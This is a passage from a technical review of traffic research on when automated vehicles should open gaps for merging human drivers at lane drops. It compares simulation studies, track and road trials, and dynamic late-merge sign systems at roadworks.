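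The 31 metres should not be used directly in a yielding rule. Li and colleagues simulate a reaction time of 0.6 seconds instead of the 1.8 they give as the usual value, which shortens the safe distance at 28 m/s from about 52 metres to 18. The roles are also reversed, because the merging vehicle in their study is automated. When a human driver merges at a lane drop, the yielding vehicle must depend on that driver's behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the human driver's objectives are known, which is difficult to achieve on a real road.

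*HCOMC* (2025), an on-ramp design for mixed traffic on two-lane highways, combines planned merging with an optimiser that balances several goals, and similarly relies on models of how human drivers follow and change lanes. *An Integrated Lane Change Control Method for Freeway Segments with Lane Drop* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) needs only one figure for the whole traffic stream, the share of drivers who comply with instructions. Its method combines optimisation with a learned policy and improved flow and speed by 3 to 6 per cent over either approach alone, but it directs lane changes and does not open gaps.

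A learned policy needs no explicit description of the driver when it runs because it learned typical behaviour in training, but its quality is limited by that of the simulated drivers it trained with. Peng and colleagues start from such a policy and add plans that temporarily override it. Each plan specifies a trigger zone, the automated vehicles that take part, their target speeds, and when each vehicle starts and stops. They search for good plans using a model that estimates each human driver's habits from recent movements, then test the most promising ones in a separate simulator before any vehicle uses them.

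In one plan, a vehicle in a through lane holds 18 m/s for 120 seconds. Twenty seconds after that vehicle starts, another in the dropped lane begins holding 22 m/s for 180 seconds. The plan regulates the whole stream rather than making room for one particular driver, so it is evidence by analogy. Where three lanes became two, with 2,800 vehicles an hour and 60 per cent of them automated, the set of plans cut total delay by 14.3 per cent compared with the learned policy alone. Drivers who started in the through lane furthest from the merge were the worst affected, losing an average of 6.2 seconds each.

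A controller that looks only a few seconds ahead could miss that gain, because it comes late. In one run, the plans had added 201 vehicle-seconds of delay after one minute, so a controller that evaluated them at that point would have rejected them. They showed a small net saving by the end of the third minute and had saved 15,021 vehicle-seconds after 15 minutes.

### Switching yielding off

CCM's courtesy condition depends on who is ahead, not on how busy the road is, so an automated vehicle opens the same 2.0-second gap on a quiet road as on a full one. Larsson and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the weight given to others could vary with traffic density, falling to zero in free flow, but left this for future work.

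The lane-drop designs of 2025 and 2026 described above do not specify a flow or density at which vehicles should stop yielding. Ma and colleagues' method does not involve yielding. Peng and colleagues' vehicles return to the learned policy when a plan ends, but the plan specifies positions and timings, not the traffic conditions in which to stop using it. They tested only one demand level and one penetration rate. Even under those conditions, total delay rose in 45 of the 192 test runs, so a way to recognise those cases in advance would be valuable.

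Some rules compare gains with losses, so they need no separate condition for when to stop yielding. Under local utilitarianism, the vehicle does not yield in free flow, because a driver who can merge at full speed without help gains nothing. It also has little reason to yield in a slow queue, where the merging driver gains roughly what the yielding vehicle loses. The rule fails near capacity, because most of the loss there falls on followers, whom it does not count. Adding their delay would fix this, but the vehicle would then need to know how much spare headway they have.

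A switch that depends on measured flow must allow for noise. At a combined flow of 1,600 vehicles an hour, about 27 vehicles pass each minute, and if they arrive at random, the count typically varies by about 5 either way. On a lane with a capacity of 2,000, a true flow ratio of 0.8 could therefore be measured as 0.65 or 0.95. Averaging over five minutes narrows the range to about 0.73 to 0.87, but the vehicle then reacts later to a breakdown. Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming yielding would also help, such as stopping when the ratio rises above 0.85 and resuming only when it falls below 0.75. The switch also needs a separate speed check, because a queue can have the same flow as a quiet road.

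*Gap setting control strategy for connected and automated vehicles* (Chung, Ka and colleagues, 2024) proposes strategies for lane drops that use the gap settings already available in commercial adaptive cruise control. A vehicle could stop yielding simply by returning to its normal setting, but a sudden change could close the gap on a driver who is already moving into it. The vehicle should therefore start no new yields but finish any that a driver has begun to use.

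## What simulations report at each level of traffic

To switch yielding off at the right moment, a designer needs to know the traffic level at which it stops helping. In most simulations, cooperation gains little in light traffic and most when a road is close to capacity or somewhat over it. The studies differ on where the gain starts and stops, and much of it comes from something other than yielding. In only three of the seven studies compared below do automated vehicles open gaps for human drivers. All three are set at on-ramps, so they apply to lane drops by analogy, and one of them doesn't vary the traffic level.

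### Gaps for human drivers

A platoon of trucks driving 0.3 to 0.7 seconds apart leaves almost no room for a car to merge. In *Benefits and Risks of Truck Platooning on Freeway Operations Near Entrance Ramp*, Wang, van Maarseveen and colleagues (2019) simulated platoons of two or three trucks on a two-lane Dutch motorway with an on-ramp and a 350-metre acceleration lane. The simulated human drivers match speeds before merging, temporarily accept short headways and make room for others. The model gives a capacity of 2,056 vehicles an hour per lane and reproduces the capacity drop.

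The simulations covered four traffic levels, with combined motorway and ramp flows equal to 0.22, 0.57, 0.83 and 1.22 times the capacity of both lanes. At the three lower ratios, platoons made little difference to total travel time or outflow. At 1.22, with every truck (about a fifth of all vehicles) able to join a platoon, total travel time fell by 16 per cent and the highest outflow rose by 19 per cent. But about 57 of the 1,000 ramp vehicles each hour reached the end of the acceleration lane without finding a gap, and the simulator deleted them.

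Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. When trucks opened gaps, every vehicle merged. When trucks could move to the left lane instead, failed merges in congestion fell by up to half, but hardly any trucks moved over in free flow because the left lane was too full or too fast. Keeping the trucks 0.9 seconds apart prevented 35 to 60 per cent of the failures in free flow but had no effect on merging in congestion.

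With yielding, the saving in travel time shrank from 16 to 9 per cent and the gain in outflow from 19 to 15 per cent. That difference is a poor measure of how much yielding slows traffic, because the runs without it deleted the vehicles that were hardest to fit in. The remaining 9 per cent saving comes from trucks driving closer together, not from yielding. In the baseline without platoons, human drivers made room and every ramp vehicle merged, so yielding restored a courtesy that the platoons had removed. No runs covered ratios between 0.83 and 1.22, where a yielding rule matters most.

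*Developing Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation Tools for Connected and Automated Vehicle Applications* (Ma, Guo and Huang, 2021) simulated 21 km of Interstate 66 in Virginia for FHWA, using VISSIM calibrated to 2015 traffic. In its version of cooperative merging, a vehicle on the ramp requests a gap, and a vehicle on the main road slows down or changes lanes to provide one. If the nearest vehicle is too close to slow in time, it keeps its speed and the next one makes room. Human drivers whose cars have a radio link ("connected" cars) also take part, both requesting gaps and opening them.

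Without any of this technology, delay averaged about 33 seconds per vehicle at the 2015 demand and about 23 minutes at 130 per cent of that demand. With a third of vehicles connected, including a quarter that were automated, cooperative merging cut total delay by 59 per cent at the lower demand and 86 per cent at the higher. Most of that reduction probably had little to do with making room, since advisory speeds upstream of bottlenecks cut delay by 57 and 79 per cent with the same mix of vehicles and without creating any gaps. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the steadier driving of automated vehicles.

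A better test is to add cooperative merging to traffic that already has advisory speeds and, if it includes automated vehicles, close following. The published totals allow this comparison at 130 per cent demand.

| Connected vehicles (including automated) | Automated vehicles | Delay without cooperative merging | Delay with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 22,494 h | 21,302 h | −5% |
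| 100% | 0% | 20,864 h | 18,387 h | −12% |
| 33% | 25% | 1,482 h | 1,251 h | −16% |
| 67% | 25% | 1,802 h | 1,596 h | −11% |
| 100% | 25% | 1,637 h | 2,065 h | +26% |
| 67% | 50% | 240 h | 240 h | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 227 h | 243 h | +7% |

Gap creation helped in four of these mixes, made no difference in one and made traffic worse in two. The worst result came when every vehicle was connected but only a quarter were automated. Ma and colleagues saw a similar deterioration when they ran cooperative merging alone, which they attribute to human drivers slowing down and changing lanes less evenly than automated vehicles when making room. That doesn't explain why gap creation helped when no vehicles were automated. Perhaps traffic in those runs was already so congested that uneven braking could hardly make it worse.

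In the initial runs, poorly chosen settings could make vehicles open gaps too often, which slowed traffic overall. Gap creation can therefore help or hurt traffic on the same road at the same demand, depending on which vehicles yield and how often. A threshold based only on flow would not account for this.

There is no such comparison at the lower demand level. The published figures for cooperative merging at that level also match those for advisory speeds in every run without automated vehicles, which may be a copying error, so they are not good evidence that human drivers help by making room on a less crowded road.

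### Gaps for automated vehicles

Simulations of fully automated, fully coordinated traffic can show how much a well-organised merge saves as traffic grows, but they are evidence only by analogy for drivers merging at a lane drop. *Flow-level Coordination of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Multilane Freeway Ramp Merging* (Zhu, Tasic and Qu, 2022) simulates a two-lane freeway with a one-lane ramp in VISSIM. Ramp vehicles stop and wait until a group has formed. A vehicle in the outer lane then slows down upstream to open a gap, and the group accelerates into it.

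How much the vehicle opening the gap slows, and how far ahead of the merge, depends on the traffic. At the lightest traffic level, it slows from 120 to 98.5 km/h about 690 metres before the merge to let in a group of four. At the heaviest, it slows to 81 km/h more than 1.1 km before the merge to let in 14.

| Freeway flow per lane | Ramp flow | Average delay without coordination | Average delay with it | Saving |
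|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 vehicles/h | 300 vehicles/h | 3.9 s | 2.6 s | 1.3 s |
| 2,000 vehicles/h | 400 vehicles/h | 6.9 s | 4.2 s | 2.7 s |
| 2,000 vehicles/h | 500 vehicles/h | 11.8 s | 6.6 s | 5.2 s |
| 2,200 vehicles/h | 300 vehicles/h | 8.5 s | 3.9 s | 4.6 s |
| 2,200 vehicles/h | 400 vehicles/h | 17.2 s | 6.2 s | 10.9 s |
| 2,200 vehicles/h | 500 vehicles/h | 78.8 s | 10.7 s | 68.1 s |

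Coordination cuts delay by 33 per cent at the lightest level of traffic and 86 per cent at the heaviest, but it saves about 50 times as much time at the heaviest. The jump comes from preventing a breakdown, which happened only at the heaviest level and only without coordination. Even the lightest level is busy by ordinary standards. Zhu and colleagues left out low demand because they expected it not to need central control, so their results show where the gain becomes large but not where it disappears.

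The method also depends on a lane that many lane drops don't have. When the outer lane slows, some of its vehicles move to the inner lane, which leaves this flow to coordinate with the ramp:

q₀ = q − ρ(C − q)

Here q is the flow per lane upstream, C is the capacity of the inner lane, and ρ is the share of the inner lane's spare capacity used by vehicles that move over. With 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane and 500 on the ramp, the method needs groups of 8 when ρ is 1 and groups of 17 when ρ is 0.1. When ρ is 0, it finds no workable plan. Where two lanes become one, through-lane vehicles have no other lane to move into, so ρ is always 0.

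Florida Department of Transportation's *Application of Digital Twins for Testing Connectivity, Automation, and Cooperation Applications* (2026) describes a newer simulation of a freeway work zone with one lane blocked, a layout much closer to a lane drop. The simulated flows are 1,000 and 2,200 vehicles an hour per lane. One automated vehicle has to leave the blocked lane. In the baseline, it merges among human drivers who don't cooperate. In the version most like yielding, it merges into the middle of an automated platoon that opens a gap.

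| Measure | 1,000 vehicles/h, no cooperation | 1,000 vehicles/h, gap in platoon | 2,200 vehicles/h, no cooperation | 2,200 vehicles/h, gap in platoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change lanes | 2.8 s | 2.7 s | 4.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Hardest braking by the vehicle behind | 1.0 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| Upstream speed oscillation | 5% | 53% | 56% | 44% |

At the higher flow, opening a gap made the merge quicker and calmer. At the lower flow, it saved almost no time, and the vehicle behind braked harder. The likely cause is the size of the gap, not opening one. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the merging vehicle entered at about 60 km/h, only 0.85 seconds ahead of a vehicle travelling slightly faster. The researchers recommend setting a minimum headway and a minimum time to collision for the vehicles ahead and behind.

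These results don't provide a threshold. They cover only two traffic levels, and at the higher one the merging vehicle travelled at only 29 km/h, so the road was already congested rather than just full. The comparison also replaces human drivers in the through lane with an automated platoon, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making room. At the higher flow, joining the front or back of the platoon, which didn't require a gap in the middle, produced more oscillation than no cooperation.

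### Early lane choice around an obstacle

Of these studies, the one by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues covers the range of traffic most thoroughly, but vehicles using its method, FORESEE, do not open gaps. Each vehicle estimates a lane's speed from the slowest vehicle within 500 metres ahead and uses it to decide whether to be in that lane. It moves into a slower right lane only if its desired speed is below about 1.3 times that lane's speed, or about 102 km/h when the right lane is moving at 80 km/h. A vehicle changes lanes only if neither it nor the vehicle behind it in the new lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s².

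The simulated road is a 5 km loop with three lanes each way, and cars make up 80 per cent of the traffic. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues varied density from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre per lane and ran each setting 40 times. The baseline is MOBIL at full politeness, which still doesn't make any vehicle open a space.

Without an obstacle, the two methods gave almost the same average speed at very low and very high densities. In light traffic, vehicles could change lanes freely with either method, and in very dense traffic they rarely found space to change. At densities in between, the average speed was higher with one method than the other. At 20 vehicles per kilometre per lane, it increased the average from 87.2 to 91.7 km/h, or about 5 per cent.

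With a stationary obstacle in the right lane, average speed rose by 8 to 10 per cent, most clearly at densities up to about 30. Early lane choice also cut the number of vehicles stuck behind the obstacle by a factor of four to six. The slowest 1 per cent of cars gained most, and their average speed rose by 53 to 93 per cent. These gains are partly due to the baseline, in which drivers learn of the obstacle only when they reach it or its queue. At a real lane closure, drivers get more notice from signs, so shared data would probably add less.

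The reported increases in "road capacity", 532 vehicles an hour without the obstacle and 942 with it, are also easy to misread. At 20 vehicles per kilometre per lane, a speed gain of about 4.5 km/h adds 90 vehicles an hour to each lane, or roughly 540 across all six lanes. The 532 figure is therefore the increase in total flow across both directions at one fixed density, not an increase in the maximum flow of a lane.

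All these results assume that every vehicle uses the method. In a check where only half did, vehicles still sorted themselves by speed, though less strongly. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues did not publish how this lower share affected average speed or the queue at the obstacle.

The paper considers yielding in a section on coordinating manoeuvres. It counts how often a vehicle wants to change lanes but cannot do so without someone braking too hard. The vehicle behind in the next lane could then slow down to make room. On a road without an obstacle, the count rises with density, then falls at 35 and 40 vehicles per kilometre per lane, because the whole road has slowed and changing lanes no longer helps. Behind an obstacle, the count keeps rising, because vehicles within 500 metres of it want to leave the blocked lane at any density, and those further back want to leave once the queue reaches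 the stretch they can see.

That measures how many drivers might use a gap, not what they or anyone else would gain from it. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues did not simulate the extra gaps, and they warn that the braking needed to create them could disturb traffic, especially at high density, which is also when gaps are most needed.

### What learned policies added

Two older studies let automated vehicles learn by trial and error how to treat the traffic around them. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) trained vehicles on a highway with a merging ramp. Some were rewarded only for their own progress, some also for that of other automated vehicles, and some for that of human drivers as well. In 2,000 test episodes, a simulated human driver usually failed to merge unless the automated vehicles were rewarded for human drivers' progress.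 In one example, an automated vehicle slowed down, moved left to let the driver in, then returned to its lane and normal speed.

In Toghi and colleagues' simulation, helping the merging driver is always valuable. They excluded episodes in which the driver could merge easily or the automated vehicles could not help, and a driver who fails to merge cannot stop and hits a barrier. The experiment therefore shows that automated vehicles can learn to make room when someone needs it, but it leaves out the cases in which yielding wastes time. The researchers also report no results by traffic level.

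*Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) studied a small-scale version of the approach to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, in which four lanes become two and then one. The simulations used SUMO with its standard driver model. Without control, congestion never formed at inflows below 2,300 vehicles an hour and almost always formed above 2,500. Once it formed, outflow fell to about 1,550.

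The simulated automated vehicles learned to wait before the bottleneck and hold back the traffic behind them, much as a ramp signal does. With 3,500 vehicles an hour arriving, the best policy raised outflow from a baseline of 1,550 vehicles an hour to 1,817 when 5 per cent of vehicles were automated and to 2,034 when 40 per cent were, gains of about 17 and 31 per cent. At 10 per cent automated, outflow was about 100 vehicles an hour lower if the automated vehicles relied only on their own sensors and had no count of the other vehicles in the bottleneck. When fewer than 2,300 vehicles an hour arrived, there was no congestion to prevent.

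Vinitsky and colleagues disabled lane changing in the main experiments, so lanes joined in pairs. Drivers did not have to look for a gap in the next lane, and automated vehicles did not have to let a particular driver in. When human drivers were allowed to change lanes, outflow dropped sharply at low penetration rates because each time an automated vehicle moved off, other drivers moved into its lane and followed it through. Lane changes are instantaneous in SUMO, which may exaggerate the problem. The same thing could still happen at a lane drop if a yielding vehicle holds back one lane while drivers can use another.

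Vinitsky and colleagues also found that when two vehicles are trained to yield, both could learn to wait forever. Each vehicle earned a reward when another left the road, but only while it was still on the road itself. If one went ahead and the other waited, only the one that waited earned the reward. During training, the researchers sent departing vehicles back to the start so they could keep earning rewards.

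By 2026, researchers were combining learned policies with other methods. Peng and colleagues did this in the controller described earlier, but they tested it at only one demand level. The newer controllers are more sophisticated, but tests of them have added little to what is known about the traffic levels at which making room is worthwhile.

### The results side by side

The table lists the clearest result from each study. For Interstate 66, it uses the comparison that isolates cooperative merging.

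| Study | Road | Vehicles that cooperate | Traffic tested | Baseline | Main result | Where the gain shrinks or ends | Gaps for human drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, truck platoons | Two lanes and an on-ramp | Up to 100% of trucks, about 21% of traffic | Combined ratio 0.22 to 1.22 | No platoons | Travel time −9% with yielding at 1.22 | Little effect of platoons at 0.83 or below | Yes |
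| Ma and colleagues, Interstate 66 | 21 km with several ramps | 0 to 100% | 100% and 130% of 2015 demand | Same traffic without gap creation | Delay −16% to +26% at 130% demand | Depends on who yields | Yes, if connected |
| Toghi and colleagues | Highway and ramp | Several automated vehicles | Not varied | Selfish automated vehicles | Fewer failed merges and crashes | Not tested | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two lanes and an on-ramp | 100% | 2,000 or 2,200 vehicles/h per lane, plus ramp | No coordination | 1.3 to 68 s saved per vehicle | Smallest at the lowest flow tested | No |
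| Florida Department of Transportation | Work zone, one lane blocked | A merging vehicle and a platoon | 1,000 and 2,200 vehicles/h per lane | Human drivers who don't cooperate | Calmer merge at 2,200 | More braking and oscillation at 1,000 | No |
| Molina-Masegosa and colleagues | Three lanes each way, right lane blocked | 100% | 10 to 40 vehicles/km per lane | MOBIL | Speed +8 to 10% | Above about 30 vehicles/km per lane | No |
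| Vinitsky and colleagues | Four lanes to two to one | 5 to 40% | 400 to 3,500 vehicles/h in total | No control | Outflow +17 to 31% | No congestion below 2,300 vehicles/h | No |

There was little to gain in light traffic in any study that tested it, including Jiang and colleagues' work-zone simulations. The results for heavy traffic are less clear. Early lane choice stops helping in very dense traffic because vehicles cannot find space, whereas holding vehicles back, as on the model of the Bay Bridge, helps most when demand far exceeds capacity. None of these studies measured the traffic level at which creating gaps for human drivers stops helping, but there is reason to expect such a limit because, by the earlier calculation, spare headway runs out at capacity.

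### Why the thresholds cannot be pooled

The same flow fills a lane to very different degrees in different simulators, so these figures cannot reliably be averaged into one rule, such as "yield between 1,500 and 2,000 vehicles an hour".

| Simulated road | Capacity per lane | Flow ratio at 2,000 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified four-lane freeway (Ma and colleagues) | 1,780 vehicles/h | 1.12 |
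| Dutch motorway (Wang and colleagues) | 2,056 vehicles/h | 0.97 |
| Loop with obstacle (Molina-Masegosa and colleagues) | about 2,960 vehicles/h | 0.68 |
| Two lanes and ramp (Zhu and colleagues) | about 3,340 vehicles/h | 0.60 |

The first two capacities come from the published simulations, although Ma and colleagues measured theirs on a simplified stretch of freeway rather than on their model of Interstate 66. The other two are theoretical limits, calculated here from the published driver settings. The calculation for the loop assumes a lane of identical cars, each 5 metres long, with a desired speed of 120 km/h and a headway setting of only 0.8 seconds. Simulated traffic falls short of such limits, and on the road with the ramp it broke down at about 2,450 vehicles an hour per lane. Even so, a flow that exceeds the capacity of one simulated road can be well below the capacity of another.

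The threshold also depends on the share of vehicles that are automated. On the simplified freeway that Ma and colleagues used to measure capacity, close following raised capacity by 14 per cent when a quarter of vehicles were automated and by 81 per cent when all were. Traffic that forms a long queue at one share may therefore flow freely at a higher one, so a threshold in vehicles per hour would have to change as the share grows.

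The size of the capacity drop matters just as much, because it limits how much outflow can be recovered. In the Bay Bridge model, outflow falls by roughly a third, from about 2,300 to 1,550 vehicles an hour, compared with 5 to 15 per cent at most real lane drops. If a real lane drop loses 10 per cent, complete recovery would raise its outflow by only 11 per cent, less than the smallest gain that Vinitsky and colleagues report. A simulator with no capacity drop errs in the other direction, because it omits the benefit of preventing a breakdown by yielding.

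A closed loop distorts the results differently. The number of vehicles on it never changes, so a queue cannot keep growing for an hour as it does when demand exceeds capacity on an open road. Vehicles that get past the obstacle sooner also return to it sooner. Average density is also a poor guide to conditions at the obstacle. On a 5 km loop, an average of 30 vehicles per kilometre per lane could mean evenly spread traffic, or a 1.5 km queue at 80 vehicles per kilometre and 3.5 km of almost empty road at 8. An automated vehicle would need to behave very differently in those two cases.

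The choice of baseline may be the largest source of error. MOBIL drivers never slow down to let anyone in, and the selfish vehicles in Toghi and colleagues' tests leave a merging driver to crash. But Cassidy and Ahn observed real drivers taking turns in slow queues, and some drivers make room at speed. Comparing automated vehicles with drivers who never yield therefore overstates how much the automated vehicles' yielding adds. The truck-platoon study avoids this problem, and in it yielding only returned merging to normal. Real drivers can also be less cooperative than simulations assume. Georgia DOT notes that models of how automated vehicles and human drivers interact often assume cooperation, which leaves out aggressive merging.

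A designer who wants a threshold for a particular lane drop will therefore have to find it in one simulator, matched to that site. The simulated road should have the site's capacity and capacity drop, and the simulated human drivers should make room about as often as real ones do. The designer can then test the same automated vehicles at traffic flows that increase in small steps, with and without gap creation, keeping everything else the same.

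Each traffic flow needs many simulation runs because chance can easily hide a small gain. Ma and colleagues used five runs per setting, and Zhu and colleagues used ten. On the model of the Bay Bridge, the reported spread in outflow with 5 per cent of vehicles automated was 80 vehicles an hour, more than the 71 gained by doubling the number of automated vehicles.

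## Trials on real roads and studies of human drivers

No published road trial appears to have measured how total delay changes when automated vehicles make room for human drivers at a lane drop. Several tests show that automated vehicles can open a gap or coordinate a merge, but these tests involved only a few vehicles or very light traffic. Highway agencies have measured queues and throughput at real lane closures, but they were testing changes to road signs rather than to vehicles. Driving-simulator studies show which gaps people take when nobody makes room for them.

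### Tests of the manoeuvre

In the test that most resembled a lane drop, an automated truck made room for a human driver. Alston, Pierce and colleagues ran two automated trucks 30.5 metres apart at 56 km/h on a test track (*Automated platoon manipulation in merging scenarios using trajectory estimation of connected vehicles*). A person drove a car from a standstill along a 168-metre stretch that served as an on-ramp.

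The car carried a radio that broadcast its position and speed. The rear truck used this data to predict when the car and both trucks would reach the merge point, allowing for the car's acceleration. If the car was expected to arrive between the two trucks, the rear truck widened its gap towards 60 metres. It did this gradually, to avoid using its main brakes, and stopped falling back once it detected the car in front of it.

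In one run, the car was predicted to arrive 0.15 seconds before the rear truck. The rule required a margin of at least 0.125 seconds, so the truck opened the gap and the car merged into it. At 56 km/h, 0.15 seconds is only 2.3 metres, so a small error in predicting the driver's acceleration could have reversed the decision. The rule still needs some margin, because in earlier simulations without one, some vehicles ended up less than 0.6 metres apart.

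Opening the full gap would delay the truck by about 1.9 seconds. With only three vehicles on the track, the test couldn't show how that delay would affect traffic behind the truck. The truck also had more information about the car than it would have about most cars today, which broadcast nothing.

The 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge included a lane drop but no human drivers who needed to merge. Ten European teams competed on the A270 between Helmond and Eindhoven in the Netherlands (ERTICO, *Halmstad team Sweden won Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge 2016*, 2016). In one of the two scenarios, roadworks reduced two lanes to one, and a line of vehicles in the left lane had to merge into a line in the right. Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues explain in *Cooperative automated maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (2017) that the design assumed every vehicle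 was cooperative and did not cover mixed traffic.

The challenge did address a problem that yielding vehicles would face at a busy lane drop. If every vehicle in a line opens a gap at once, the delays add up towards the back. If five vehicles each add 15 metres, for example, the fifth has to fall back 75 metres. Opening the gaps one at a time avoids this but takes longer.

Ploeg and colleagues combined the two approaches. Both lines first received a roadside message to slow to 40 km/h, and the lead cars set their relative positions. Each right-lane vehicle then paired up with the nearest suitable vehicle ahead in the left lane, and all of them opened part of their gaps at the same time. This mostly shifted one line relative to the other, so it was unlikely to cause hard braking.

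Matching speeds beforehand makes merging easier but can delay traffic. Slowing from 60 to 40 km/h adds 30 seconds to every kilometre, which on a quiet road would far exceed the delay from a few awkward merges. If the roadworks already require 40 km/h, matching speeds adds no such delay. The competition assessed how well each team performed, not whether traffic as a whole saved time.

CARMA, the US government's research programme on cooperative automated driving, has tested merging on a closed track in Florida. FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes tests with up to five vehicles that could control their own speed and steering under a driver's supervision. In the main scenario, two vehicles formed a platoon at 35 mph (56 km/h) and slowed to 30 mph. A third vehicle, similarly equipped, sent the leader a request to join.

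The vehicles joined at the front and the rear of the platoon. FHWA left tests of opening a gap in the middle, and trials on public roads, for later. The throughput gains listed in the fact sheet, up to 28 per cent overall and 80 per cent at a bottleneck, come from simulations, not track tests. In CARMA's work-zone scenario for cars, the two directions of a two-lane road take turns using the one open lane, so no vehicles merge from a dropped lane.

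An earlier FHWA experiment took place on a public road, the I-95 managed lane in Northern Virginia. *Applying Bundled Speed-Harmonization, Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control, and Cooperative-Merge Applications* (2021) describes the experiment, which combined advisory speeds, close following and cooperative merging in a small number of vehicles. The researchers compared the vehicles' speeds, headways and spacing in automated and manual runs. They ran some tests with the lane closed to other traffic and others in light traffic, so the results can't show what happens near capacity, where followers have little spare headway.

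Human drivers can also make room when told to. In *A Cooperative Freeway Merge Assistance System using Connected Vehicles* (2018), three drivers tested an advice system at on-ramps on Interstate 26 in Tennessee. Two drove on the freeway, and the third timed the merge to create a conflict with the leading car. The merges succeeded, but the system did not reliably advise every driver and did not account for curved ramps.

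| Test | Road | Who merged | Who could make room | What the test examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alston and colleagues | Test track with a mock ramp | A human driver with a radio | An automated truck | Predicted arrival times and distances |
| Ploeg and colleagues | Two lanes into one | Cooperative automated vehicles | Cooperative automated vehicles | Each team's performance |
| FHWA, CARMA | Closed track | An equipped vehicle | A platoon, but without a gap in the middle | Joining at the front or rear |
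| FHWA, I-95 | Managed lane | An equipped vehicle | Other equipped vehicles | Speeds, headways and spacing |
| Interstate 26 | Public on-ramps | A human driver with advice | Human drivers with advice | Whether the advice was workable |

### Merge advice at roadworks

Field trials at roadworks come closer to measuring the effects yielding might have, because they observe real queues of human drivers. However, they test when drivers should merge, not whether others should slow down to let them in, so any conclusions about yielding must be drawn by analogy.

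Minnesota's transport department tested a dynamic late merge system, which changes its advice according to traffic. When traffic flowed freely, ordinary warning signs encouraged drivers to merge early. When the average speed near the merge point stayed below 30 mph (48 km/h), three electronic signs switched on. The first, about three miles before the closure, warned of stopped traffic and told drivers to use both lanes. The last, about 500 feet (150 metres) before the lane began to narrow, told them to take turns.

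*Place portable changeable message signs (CMS) on the shoulder or median* (2005), from the US transport department's Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Joint Program Office, summarises the results. The queue was 35 per cent shorter, and drivers used the two lanes almost equally. But throughput fell slightly, and travel times did not change by a statistically significant amount.

According to the summary, throughput was lower because some drivers didn't follow the advice. In the first days, the dropped lane was often empty beside a slow through lane. Some drivers stayed in the dropped lane but kept pace with the through lane, which blocked everyone behind them. A few angry drivers passed them on the shoulder or median. Blocking became much less common as drivers got used to the system.

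A further evaluation in 2004 covered sites on I-494, US 52 and I-35, among others. According to the ITS Joint Program Office's *Consider changeable message sign (CMS) positioning, data archive requirements, and traffic demand* (2008), many more drivers used the dropped lane when the electronic signs were on. Sign position also affected compliance. On northbound I-494, drivers merged at a fixed merge sign instead of at the electronic one. On the southbound road, where the two signs stood side by side, early merging fell significantly.

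The evaluation found no need for the system at sites where demand never exceeds 1,500 vehicles an hour. That figure is a guide to whether to install the signs, not when to switch them on. It needs adjusting for each site because work zone capacity varies so much.

The Minnesota system also switched on overnight when there was little traffic. Its roadside sensors estimated speed poorly when few vehicles passed, because they relied on an assumed vehicle length. A yielding rule that depended on the same sensors could make automated vehicles open gaps on an almost empty road.

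Results elsewhere were mostly better, although the systems differed:

- In Maryland, Kang, Chang and Paracha found that a properly deployed dynamic late merge system increased total throughput compared with conventional merge control. They warned that it could cause excessive conflicts between vehicles if its advice did not fit with the fixed signs.
- Pesti, Jessen and colleagues compared late merging with Nebraska's conventional layout and found that late merging was safer and more efficient. The conventional layout normally worked well until congestion developed.
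- Near Detroit, a dynamic lane merge system raised afternoon peak speeds by 15 per cent but did not change morning ones, according to ITS Joint Program Office's *Source References*. It also reduced aggressive driving.

The morning and afternoon results near Detroit differed, so one rush hour is not enough to judge a yielding rule. Even at a single site, the same system can help at one time of day and make no difference at another.

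Some systems encourage early merging instead. *US-131 in Kalamazoo, Michigan* describes five trailers placed 1,500 feet (460 metres) apart, with signs that banned passing in the left lane when their lights flashed. The trailer nearest the merge point flashed all the time. As traffic grew, sensors switched on the trailers further upstream, one after another, at occupancies of 5, 7, 9 and 11 per cent. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of a detector.

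Density is occupancy divided by the length of road that each vehicle covers. If that length is about 6 metres, the Kalamazoo thresholds correspond to 8, 12, 15 and 18 vehicles per kilometre of lane. In the earlier example, a free-flowing lane reaches capacity at 18.5, so the Kalamazoo system extended its no-passing zone step by step while traffic was still moving, whereas Minnesota's system acted only after speeds fell. Each set of lights in Kalamazoo stayed on for at least five minutes. A similar minimum would be a simple way to stop a yielding rule from switching on and off too often.

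ITS Joint Program Office (2013) recommends late merging to reduce delay and queue length, and early merging to reduce delay and aggressive driving where queue length is not a problem. Where two lanes become one, it suggests an early merge system for traffic of 21,500 to 34,500 vehicles a day in each direction. Daily totals can help an agency choose a site, but an automated vehicle can't use them to determine whether a queue has formed.

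Agencies are still experimenting with these systems. National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) describes proof-of-concept tests of two dynamic zipper merge systems that switch their advice much as Minnesota's does. An automated vehicle approaching such a site would need to know which advice was showing, because the advice affects where drivers will try to merge.

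### The 40 per cent figure

MnDOT gives no source for its claim that zipper merging shortens backups by as much as 40 per cent. The closest measured result from Minnesota is the 35 per cent reduction in the field test, but nothing directly links the two figures.

Either figure could come simply from spreading the same vehicles over two lanes. Suppose 200 vehicles are queuing, 154 in the through lane and 46 in the dropped lane. At 80 vehicles per kilometre, the longer queue stretches back 1.9 km. With 100 vehicles in each lane, it stretches back 1.25 km, 35 per cent shorter.

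If a is the share of queued vehicles in the longer lane, the general formula is:

reduction in queue length = 1 − 0.5/a

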